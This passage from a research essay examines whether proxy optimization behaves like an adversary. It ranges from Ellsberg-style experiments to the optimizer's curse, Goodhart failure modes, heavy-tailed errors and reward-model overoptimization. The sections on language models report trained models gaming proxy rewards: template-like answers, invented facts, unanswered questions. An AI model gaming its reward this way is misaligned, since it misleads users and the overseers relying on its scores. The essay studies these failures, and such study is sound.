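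| Videos shown | White, no coin option | White, coin option | Coin, coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| For the hedge | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Against the hedge | not run | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, most students ignored the coin, and more of them chose white, a worse bet. The video in favour of the hedge raised the share of students choosing the coin from 26 to 67 per cent. It told them nothing new about the boxes or the prizes, so Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many had not understood their options from the standard description. That is a problem for any experiment that treats such choices as direct evidence of preferences.

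Kuzmics and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity aversion appeals to people on reflection. After both videos, the share choosing white rose from 45 to 58 per cent when there was no coin option and fell from 37 to 23 per cent when there was one, as the theory would predict. The evidence for the rise is weak, because choices after both videos did not differ significantly from choices without any (p = 0.142), and the favourable video alone lowered white's share to 27 per cent. The fall is borderline (p = 0.057). The gap between 58 and 23 per cent is much clearer (p < 0.001), but they chose that comparison after seeing the data.

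The 23 per cent who bet on white are hard to explain. Suspicion about the contents of Box B doesn't explain their choice, because a filler who had already finished could not hurt someone who took the coin. The worst-case rule doesn't explain it either, because it never selects a bet that is worse in every case. But their mistake lowered their chance of winning the 10-dollar prize by only one percentage point, which is worth 10 cents.

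Kuzmics and colleagues report that several earlier experiments also offered the hedge, without explaining it, and that very few people took it. Baillon and others found a larger effect. About half of their participants made the cautious choice when there was no randomization, compared with 25 to 29 per cent when there was. In these studies people did not seem to care whether the coin was flipped before or after the draw.

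### One sealed urn, two bets

Ellsberg's three-colour bets can be hedged without flipping a coin. If both choices use the same sealed urn, the two bets with unknown odds, black and "red or yellow", together win one bet on average however the urn was filled, and so do the usual choices. If a single draw settles both choices, either pair always wins exactly one bet.

A bettor who applies the worst-case rule to each choice separately will miss this. Adding the lowest chances of winning, 0 for black and 1/3 for "red or yellow", makes the unknown pair seem to guarantee only a third of a win, compared with a whole win for the known pair. But no single urn can produce both of those lows. Dominiak and Duersch observe that the rule, read literally, treats the bettor as playing two separate games against nature, one for each choice. That would be accurate only if someone could refill or replace the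 urn between the bets.

Machina and Siniscalchi recount Raiffa's argument that a person who makes the usual choices should prefer a coin flip between the two known bets to a coin flip between the two unknown ones. Yet each flip gives exactly a 1/2 chance of 100 dollars, so Raiffa wrote, "Something must give!" The economist K. R. W. Brewer replied that the comparison applies only if the bettor is free to bet either on an event or against it, which is close to Ellsberg's own answer.

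Researchers can introduce the same hedge into experiments by accident, because they often ask for several decisions and then pay for one chosen at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes a subject who bets on an ambiguous event in one decision and against it in another. If a coin determines which decision counts, the subject has a 1/2 chance of winning whether or not the event occurs, and so faces no ambiguity. This assumes that the subject considers the decisions together and that the event is settled before the toss. To avoid the problem, Kuzmics and colleagues gave each student only one decision.

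### Paranoid Perry

The worst-case rule would be right about each bet separately only if the world responded to each bet separately. Nate Soares invented a character, Paranoid Perry, who believes that it does. Perry is a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility, but he believes that nature waits until he has chosen a bet and then picks whichever admissible distribution is worst for him.

Let *C* be the set of distributions that Perry thinks nature can choose from, and let *p\*(f)* be the one that nature picks in response to the bet *f*. Then

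$$EU_{p^*(f)}(f) = \min_{p \in C} EU_p(f)$$

Perry maximizes the left side and the maxmin rule maximizes the right side, so the two always agree. At Ellsberg's urn, Perry expects an urn without black balls if he bets on black and an urn without yellow balls if he bets on "red or yellow". So he makes the usual choices.

Perry also refuses each of the two bets on Soares's weighted coin when they are offered separately, because he expects nature to make the chance of heads 0.4 if he backs heads and 0.6 if he backs tails. But he accepts both bets together, because the pair gains him 10 cents however the coin lands, so nature's choice of odds can't hurt him.

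Perry's beliefs are coherent, but they break a condition that expected utility theory normally takes for granted. The philosopher Isaac Levi writes it out in his introduction to Ellsberg's book:

$$P(h \mid a) = P(h)$$

Here *h* is a state of the world and *a* is the option chosen. The condition is that choosing an option must not change the probability of any state. A hostile person filling the urn can then still make the odds bad, but can't adjust them in response to the colour the bettor chooses.

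Perry would be right in some situations, such as one Soares describes in which Perry has checked that the draw is fair, but an adversary has taken over the process that selects the urn after he bets. But if the weighted coin has already landed, his belief is bizarre, because he has to think that his choice of bet can affect a past event.

Soares also has the bookie offer Perry 2 to 1 odds on whichever player he picks in a tennis match that the better player would win 99 times in 100. Perry refuses because he is certain that anyone he picks will turn out to be the weaker player, so he expects to lose 97 cents on a one-dollar bet. Anyone else could pick by flipping a coin and expect to gain 50 cents. Perry would find the coin flip reassuring only if he thought nature had to decide which player was better before the coin landed.

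Soares's second character, Cautious Caul, follows the worst-case rule without sharing Perry's belief in an opponent. He thinks that every admissible world is real and cares only about the one with the worst odds, so he makes the same choices as Perry. But a preference like Caul's would not establish the case for caution in AI, which is about harm that the optimizer brings on itself. That case needs something like Perry's belief to be true.

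### When the errors are already in place

The comparison between an optimizer and a rigged urn is imperfect because a proxy's errors are normally fixed before the search begins. In the example of the text generator with three possible outputs, the proxy overrates the third output by 0.24 whether the search draws one output or a hundred. Nothing makes an output worse because the search is about to pick it, so the proxy is more like a sealed urn than like Perry's nature.

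There are exceptions, such as when people learn what a system rewards and change their behaviour to exploit it. Those people are real opponents, so the argument about self-generated adversaries isn't needed. Without a real opponent, any dependence between the choice and the error has to come from the search.

The urn formula allows for this, because *q* measures only how often the bettor's colour and the missing colour match, regardless of which came first. Suppose a sealed urn is missing one colour and has a faulty gauge that points to the missing colour nine times in ten. A bettor who trusts the gauge has a *q* of 0.9, even though nobody predicted the bet or touched the urn afterwards. An optimizer's proxy score could act as the faulty gauge, since the search chooses by a score that already contains the errors.

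## How search selects a proxy's errors

A search guided by a proxy score can select errors that were already in the proxy, because taking the highest score favours large overestimates as well as high true values.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) worked this out for analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero over many repetitions. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With five options the expected disappointment is 1.16, and with ten it is 1.54.

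Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates never avoid this on average. Let *e* be an option's estimate and *v* its true value. Let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is really best. Then

$$e_i - v_i \;\ge\; e_i - v_b \;\ge\; e_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than *b*, and the right one because no estimate is higher than *i*'s. Which option is *b* depends only on the true values, so *b*'s error averages zero. The average error of the chosen option therefore can't be below zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

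If a proxy overrates every option equally, the error doesn't affect which option a search picks. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst then picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the estimates are always too high or too low together, the chosen estimate is right on average.

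The optimizer's curse alone doesn't make a choice bad. The search does damage only if the large errors are on options that are worse than the alternatives.

### Ten actions

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

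The highest of five normal errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking good action therefore scores about 10 + 2.3, or 12, while the best-looking bad action scores about −20 + 116, or 96. The search picks a good action only if all five bad ones score below about 12. Each has a 0.63 probability of doing so, which makes the probability for all five 0.63⁵, or about 0.1. The search therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten.

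The average true value of the winner is about −17. Somebody who ignored the estimates and picked at random would average −5. The damage depends on how many actions the search compares:

| Actions of each type | Chance that a bad one wins | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 37 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 61% | 58 | −8.4 |
| 5 | 90% | 99 | −17.1 |
| 10 | 99% | 134 | −19.7 |

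With one action of each type, the search does better than a random pick. As more options are added, the selected action has a higher score but a worse result, even though a good action is always available. Someone who knew which estimates were noisy could correct for this, as discussed later in the expected-utility reply.

A higher score can also mean that an action is less likely to be good. An action that scores 11 is good about 98% of the time, but one that scores 20 almost never is, because a good action would need an error of five standard deviations to score that high.

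The search in this example picks one of the worst actions nearly as reliably as an enemy would, even though nobody wants it to fail. This happens because the bad actions have the noisy estimates. If the noise were on the good actions instead, and the bad ones had precise estimates, the same search would pick a good action about 99 times in 100. Anyone making the argument about self-generated adversaries therefore has to explain why bad options in particular would have large errors.

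### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant, divide the failures it covers into four kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The ten overrated options, all really worth 0 |
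| Extremal | Very high scores occur in conditions unlike those in which the proxy was a good guide | Wind speed follows one pattern with height near the ground and another above the atmosphere's boundary layer |
| Causal | Somebody acts on the system, and the action breaks the link between proxy and goal | Building many windmills in a windy place changes the wind |
| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goal responds to the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

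Regressional failure is the mildest kind, and no inexact measure can avoid it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the noise has the same normal distribution for every option, a higher score still means a higher expected true value. The optimizer gets less than the proxy indicated but is still right to choose the option with the highest score.

Extremal failure can happen in two ways. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The line is accurate over that stretch, but the search moves to where the curve bends away from it. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as it does above the boundary layer. The ten actions behave like this second case, since a score above about 17 usually means the opposite of a score of 11.

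Extremal and adversarial failures can look identical from outside, because the highest-scoring options may be bad in both, but the errors have different sources. In an extremal failure, the proxy relates to the goal as it would if nobody else knew about the measure, and the optimizer's own selection is enough to reach the region where that relationship breaks down. In an adversarial failure, another agent acts on what it knows or expects about the measure, so that high scores coincide with what that agent wants. Keeping the measure secret could therefore prevent an adversarial failure but not an extremal one.

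The two can also occur together. An opponent can mislead a search more easily where the proxy is already unreliable, because the opponent only has to influence a few options with extreme scores.

In these terms, a self-generated adversary is either an extremal failure or a regressional failure in which some options have much noisier scores than others. The proxy's errors exist before the search begins, so a method that avoids high scores can be effective against them, but it can still fail against a real opponent who has anticipated it.

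### Light and heavy tails

The damage from selection depends on how often very large errors occur. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa study the simplest case, in which the proxy *M* is the goal *G* plus an error ξ that is independent of *G*. The search keeps every option that scores at least *t* and picks one at random.

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. A normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1 per cent of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. In a heavy tail, values become rare much more slowly as they get more extreme. For example, if the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*², a value above 4 has a 64 per cent chance of also being above 5.

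Suppose a search finds an option with a score of 10, and the true value *G* and the error ξ are both standard normal. The score could come from an error of 10 and a true value near zero, or from 5 of each. The second is about 70 billion times more likely, because a normal distribution makes one very extreme value much rarer than two fairly extreme ones. Now suppose both densities are about 1 near zero and fall as 1/*x*³ for large *x*. One value of 10 and one near zero then have a relative likelihood of 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 15,625 for two values of 5. Under heavy tails, a high score usually comes from one extreme value, and if errors have the heavier tail, that value is usually the error.

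A small calculation shows the difference. It compares two proxies for true values that are standard normal. The first has an independent, standard normal error on every option. The second is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by 1,000 points, whatever its true value.

| Scores the search keeps | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, rare huge errors |
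|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Above 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| Above 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| Above 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| Above 5 | 2.68 | 0.00 |

The proxy with rare errors is better under mild selection, and tests on ordinary options would favor it. But options that deserve a score above 4 are much rarer than one in a thousand, so at that threshold nearly every option the search keeps scored that high because of an error. The rare error has a fixed size, so it is only a stand-in for a heavy tail.

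*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the two general results. Both assume that error and true value are independent and that true value has a finite mean.

- With light-tailed errors, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as *t* rises, as long as true value has no upper bound. "Light" here means that P(ξ > *t* + 1)/P(ξ > *t*) goes to zero, which is true of normal errors but not of exponential ones.
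- With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value returns to what it was with no selection at all. The errors must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of true value must be thinner than theirs by more than a factor of *t*.

To see why, let *f* be the density of true value and write the average after selection as

$$E[G \mid M \ge t] = \frac{\int g\, f(g)\, P(\xi \ge t-g)\,dg}{\int f(g)\, P(\xi \ge t-g)\,dg}$$

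The factor P(ξ ≥ *t* − *g*) is the chance that an option of true value *g* has enough error to pass. An option worth one point more needs one point less error. Under the light-tail condition, this makes it many times more likely to pass when *t* is high, so selection still favours better options. A heavy tail falls so slowly far out that one point makes almost no difference to the chance of passing. The factor is then nearly the same for all ordinary values of *g* and cancels, leaving the plain average of *G*. Most of the proof shows that unusual values of *g* are too rare to change this.

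"Catastrophic" in these papers means that the optimizer ends up with an average result, as if it had never searched. Thomas and Kwa leave it as an exercise to prove that independent errors can never make selection worse than a random pick, however heavy their tails. Independent errors can therefore waste all the effort of a search, but an opponent who chose the errors could easily make the result worse than random.

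Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, summarize related results that El-Mhamdi proved earlier with Hoang, also for independent errors. When both true value and error are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop independence. If *G* and ξ are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and *a* is larger than *b*, then for large *m*

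$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, each extra point of proxy score adds about two thirds of a point of true value, even though the correlation between score and true value among the selected options shrinks to zero. A falling correlation among those options therefore does not show that further selection is useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a dependent, heavy-tailed case in which selection drives true value to its minimum, which matters when comparing selection with an opponent.

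Dependence between the error and the true value can also ruin the good result for light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and its estimate has a normal error with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The errors average zero at every true value. But at high thresholds, nearly every option that passes has a true value between −1 and 1, so the average true value of the selected options can't rise much above 1, however strict the search becomes. The errors in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions are also normal and unbiased, but they are larger for the bad actions, so the search does worse than picking at random.

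Developers often try to limit over-optimization by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares how likely the new and old models are to produce each output. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when proxy scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model raises its chance of producing outputs that score above a million to 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by at least about 10 points, but its true value hardly changes. If the tail is heavy enough, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small.

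Picking the best of *n* outputs is less exposed to this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average proxy score of the chosen output grows only as a power of log *n* if rewards are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but excludes power-law tails. This limit on the proxy score doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

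Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to score text as people would. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then ran an automated search for strings of text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a very large KL divergence of 13.35. The search didn't cover every possible string, and a light-tailed score only suggests that its error is light-tailed. But if the error is light-tailed and true reward still falls under optimization, the likely cause is dependence between error and value.

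### What happens to language models

True reward does fall in many experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that gold reward in these experiments first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler.

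True reward can decline even when scores aren't noisy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments such as grid mazes, each time optimizing a proxy reward and measuring the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell. They explain this by representing the agent's possible behaviours as a shape with flat faces and each reward function as a direction in that space. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward at first. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

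*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, when a language model picks the best of *n* outputs, true reward either rises steadily with *n*, falls steadily, or peaks at a single value of *n*. Aouad and colleagues measured how the height of that peak depends on the proxy's training data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using preferences from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 outputs per prompt.

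The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. Their theory, which treats outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution, leads to the same shape:

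$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pD)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *D* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold reward, and *p* the share of possible outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithmic term, extra optimization can't raise the limit. More data raises it slowly. With *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 per cent.

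In these experiments a model plays the part of the truth, so they measure how one model's preferences diverge from another's. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories instead. They predict the gain in human-rated quality at a KL divergence of *d* as

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

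*A* measures how well the proxy agrees with the raters overall, and *B* measures how the gain curves as selection concentrates on high scores. A negative *B* means the gain is starting to level off. They estimated both from 30 per cent of the items and used them to predict the gain on the rest, with less error than when they used *A* alone.

But their tests stop at *d* = 0.1, which is less optimization than picking the better of two outputs. The usual formula for the best of *n* outputs, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, gives 0.19 for *n* = 2. When they actually trained a model, the gain, as judged by another reward model, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence. Their method can show a developer that returns are diminishing, but they acknowledge that it doesn't predict a collapse.

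The clearest recent falls come from training against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model, the medical score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

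| Model size | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The table shows the stronger judge's scores in per cent. By step 600, the largest model had lost 21.5 points on science. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift its own curve up or down but couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions. A judge whose mistakes change as the model changes could produce that pattern, so they also checked the answers and found that they had become repetitive and template-like.

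They suspected that training kept rewarding the same shortcuts because the rubric never changed, so they left out a random selection of criteria at each step. With about half of the criteria missing, the fall on science shrank to 16.4 points but was still large.

In other training runs, gold reward levels off with little or no fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxy reward models from the same two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. After 600 steps, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward since the start of training had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward never ended more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this, and the drop from the peak was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

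A steady average can hide a severe loss in one respect. Neither proxy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but they rewarded different things. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, towns and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent. The Llama proxy rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, and models trained against it left 67 and 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent.

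Training didn't magnify every error, however. Both proxies also failed to penalize answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion, yet the frequency of such answers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that training spreads the faults that a proxy scores highly, while those it merely fails to penalize stay about as common as before.

Training the Llama model against the Llama proxy reduced the share of factual questions it answered correctly from 35 per cent to 2 per cent. Selection on independent errors could not have caused this drop, so what the proxy rewarded must have worked against correctness.

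## When selected errors are as bad as an opponent's

The argument's third premise is that an optimizer faces errors as if an opponent had placed them. We can test this by comparing the search with an opponent that keeps an equally small share of the same options but chooses those with the lowest true value. The table makes this comparison for three of the earlier examples.

| Example | True value of a random pick | After hard search on the proxy | After an opponent's selection |
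|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, scores above 5 | 0 | 2.7 | −3.8 |
| Rare huge errors, scores above 5 | 0 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| Text generator, 100 draws | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

With normal errors, the options a hard search keeps score about 5.4 on average and are worth only half that, but they are still far better than a random pick. With rare huge errors, their value falls back to the average, so the search gains nothing. The search comes close to what an opponent would do only with the text generator. There, both keep the worst output whenever it turns up, and they differ only in the 13 per cent of cases where it doesn't.

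So the premise requires high scores to go with low true value, not just with large errors. In the text generator example, this happens only because somebody chose the numbers that way. The same is true of the case Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, in which selection drives true value to its minimum. But limited resources can produce the same pattern without anybody arranging it.

### Features the proxy leaves out

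Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who wants several things and a robot (their word for any AI agent) that optimizes a proxy covering only some of them. A state is a list of numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. More of any feature is better but costs more, and a state is feasible only if its total cost stays within a limit. Each feature has a lower bound.

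They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose a missing feature were still above its lower bound. The robot could reduce it slightly, freeing some resources without changing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to raise the score by increasing a feature that the proxy counts, so the state could not have been final.

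Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main illustration is a content recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When they simulated the system with each possible pair of features as the proxy, true value always ended up lower than at the start.

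Neth works through a smaller case with two features, such as happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the cost limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units of each feature, for a true value of 6.64. The highest possible *x* is about 4.25, which requires *y* to be 0.

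Suppose the optimizer starts at (3, 3), where true value is 6, and gives up *y* only when it has to:

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Some resources are unused at the start, so *x* can rise without any loss. After that, every gain in *x* reduces *y*, by a steadily larger amount per unit gained. In the last two steps, the optimizer gives up two units of *y* for a quarter of a unit of *x*.

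An optimizer that starts at (2, 2), where true value is 4, has more unused resources. It can reach (4, 2), which is worth 6, before it has to give up any *y*. It then follows the same path down to 4.25. It would have done better to stop early, but it still ends with slightly more true value than it started with.

Neth measures the loss in two ways. The ideal loss is the true value of the best feasible state minus the true value of the final state. It is 2.40 wherever the optimizer starts, and someone should be willing to give up as much as that to be able to find and maximize the true value instead. The actual loss is the true value of the starting state minus the true value of the final state. It is 1.75 when the optimizer starts at (3, 3) and −0.25 when it starts at (2, 2).

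The proxy never overrates a state in this example. Its error is *x* − (*x* + *y*), or −*y*, which is at most zero. The final state's score equals its true value, while (3, 3) is worth 3 more than its score. The search still picks the state with the highest error, as in earlier examples, but here it does harm by passing over underrated states.

### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Reducing a feature to its lower bound isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Maximizing the proxy leads to *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which also maximizes true value under the constraint. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern only if some further condition holds.

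Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called compactness. For every level of true value, the states that are at least that good and satisfy the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds on features, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. They prove that the condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that the lower bound of a missing feature is low enough.

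Neth has two criticisms of this condition. The first is that it is too weak to show that true value will fall, because the actual lower bounds may not be low enough. His example satisfies the condition, yet the optimizer that starts at (2, 2) ends with more true value than it started with, because *y* can't go below zero. If *y* could fall to −1, the final state would be worth about 3.3, less than the initial 4. If *y* could fall to −10, the final state would be worth about −5.7, because *x* would gain less than 0.1 from the lower bound on *y*.

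He also criticizes the condition as too strong, because it excludes any measure of true value that has a floor. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with an S-shaped function of *x* + *y* that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and the optimizer still trades away all of *y*, but the condition no longer holds, so the theorem no longer applies.

Neth suggests two conditions instead:

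- *Minimal Balance:* in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
- *Actual Balance:* at the start, some missing feature is above its lower bound, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then leads to a worse result than doing nothing.

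His example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state includes some beauty. The start at (3, 3) also satisfies Actual Balance, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. Actual Balance depends only on how the states rank, so a floor on true value doesn't affect it.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This reason is more convincing when things are going fairly well. People in a bad situation may have so little of the features a proxy leaves out that even a crude proxy would help them.

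Both conditions also concern only the final state. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an optimizer gets there, and Neth notes that an optimizer without enough control over the world might never reach it.

### What an opponent would do with the same resources

In Neth's example, the state (0, 0) is feasible and worth nothing, so an opponent would choose it. The proxy optimizer treats *y* as the opponent would, but it keeps *x* as high as it can. Because *x* is part of what the person wants, the optimizer ends with a true value of 4.25.

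This difference disappears if the missing feature is essential. If true value is *x* multiplied by *y*, so that each is useless without the other, the optimizer's final state is also worth nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, so he starved, and the extra gold couldn't make up for the lack of food.

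The difference also disappears if the proxy shares no features with the goal. Suppose a person wants only *x* but measures *y*, because the two usually go together. Neth points out that the theorem still applies, since it requires the proxy, but not true value, to increase with the proxy's features. Maximizing *y* then reduces *x* to zero, the lowest possible true value. The two draw on the same resources, so at the limit one can grow only if the other shrinks, even if they rose and fell together in ordinary conditions.

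Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how much is lost by treating an optimizer as an opponent when it isn't one. They first consider a worst-case robot, which must raise the proxy score but is otherwise unconstrained. It might slightly increase a feature the proxy counts while destroying a huge amount of one the proxy omits. The only way to guarantee that this robot does no harm is to switch it off immediately, which also prevents it from doing any good.

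They then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces a missing feature only as much as it must to raise the proxy score. A person can guarantee some improvement from this robot by choosing a proxy that covers the features whose increase currently adds the most true value for the resources it uses. In Neth's example, that is whichever of *x* and *y* is lower. The person has to replace the proxy before the robot moves too far, so the guarantee depends on the robot working slowly enough and accepting the change. The person also has to know which features matter most at each point, which may be difficult if they used a proxy because they couldn't measure everything.

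### When an average outcome is a catastrophe

If the gain from optimization disappears, leaving an average outcome, that seems harmless when all the options are ordinary. But a very capable agent can bring about highly unusual outcomes, most of which might be terrible.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy base a theorem on this difference. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function, unrelated to what its designer wants, might change the world beyond recognition.

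The *contemporary value* is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any information, and can be thought of as the designer's situation before deploying any AI. The *primordial value* is the best expected reward from maximizing an unrelated reward function. The theorem matters most when the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. A catastrophe is any result below a chosen threshold between the two values.

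The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent knows how its environment works and maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed in advance.
- Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- Knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which ones are desirable.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, so learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other.

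Let *v* be the threshold for catastrophe, and let ε be a number slightly above the primordial value. Let *p* be the average chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. To keep the expected result at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\varepsilon}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

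The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If the proxy identified only one safe outcome, the agent might be unable to reach it, so the proxy has to identify a long list of them. The agent can expect to go through about 1/*p* of these outcomes before finding one it can attain.

Suppose *v* is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The bracket is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is small compared with the data developers use to train AI systems. Reducing ε to one in a billion raises the requirement only to 14 million bits, but reducing *p* to one in a trillion instead raises it to 4 trillion. Whether the requirement is astronomical therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to attain any particular outcome. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent for which each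 outcome is a record of everything it will observe. Such a record might take terabytes to specify, and the chance of attaining any particular one is tiny.

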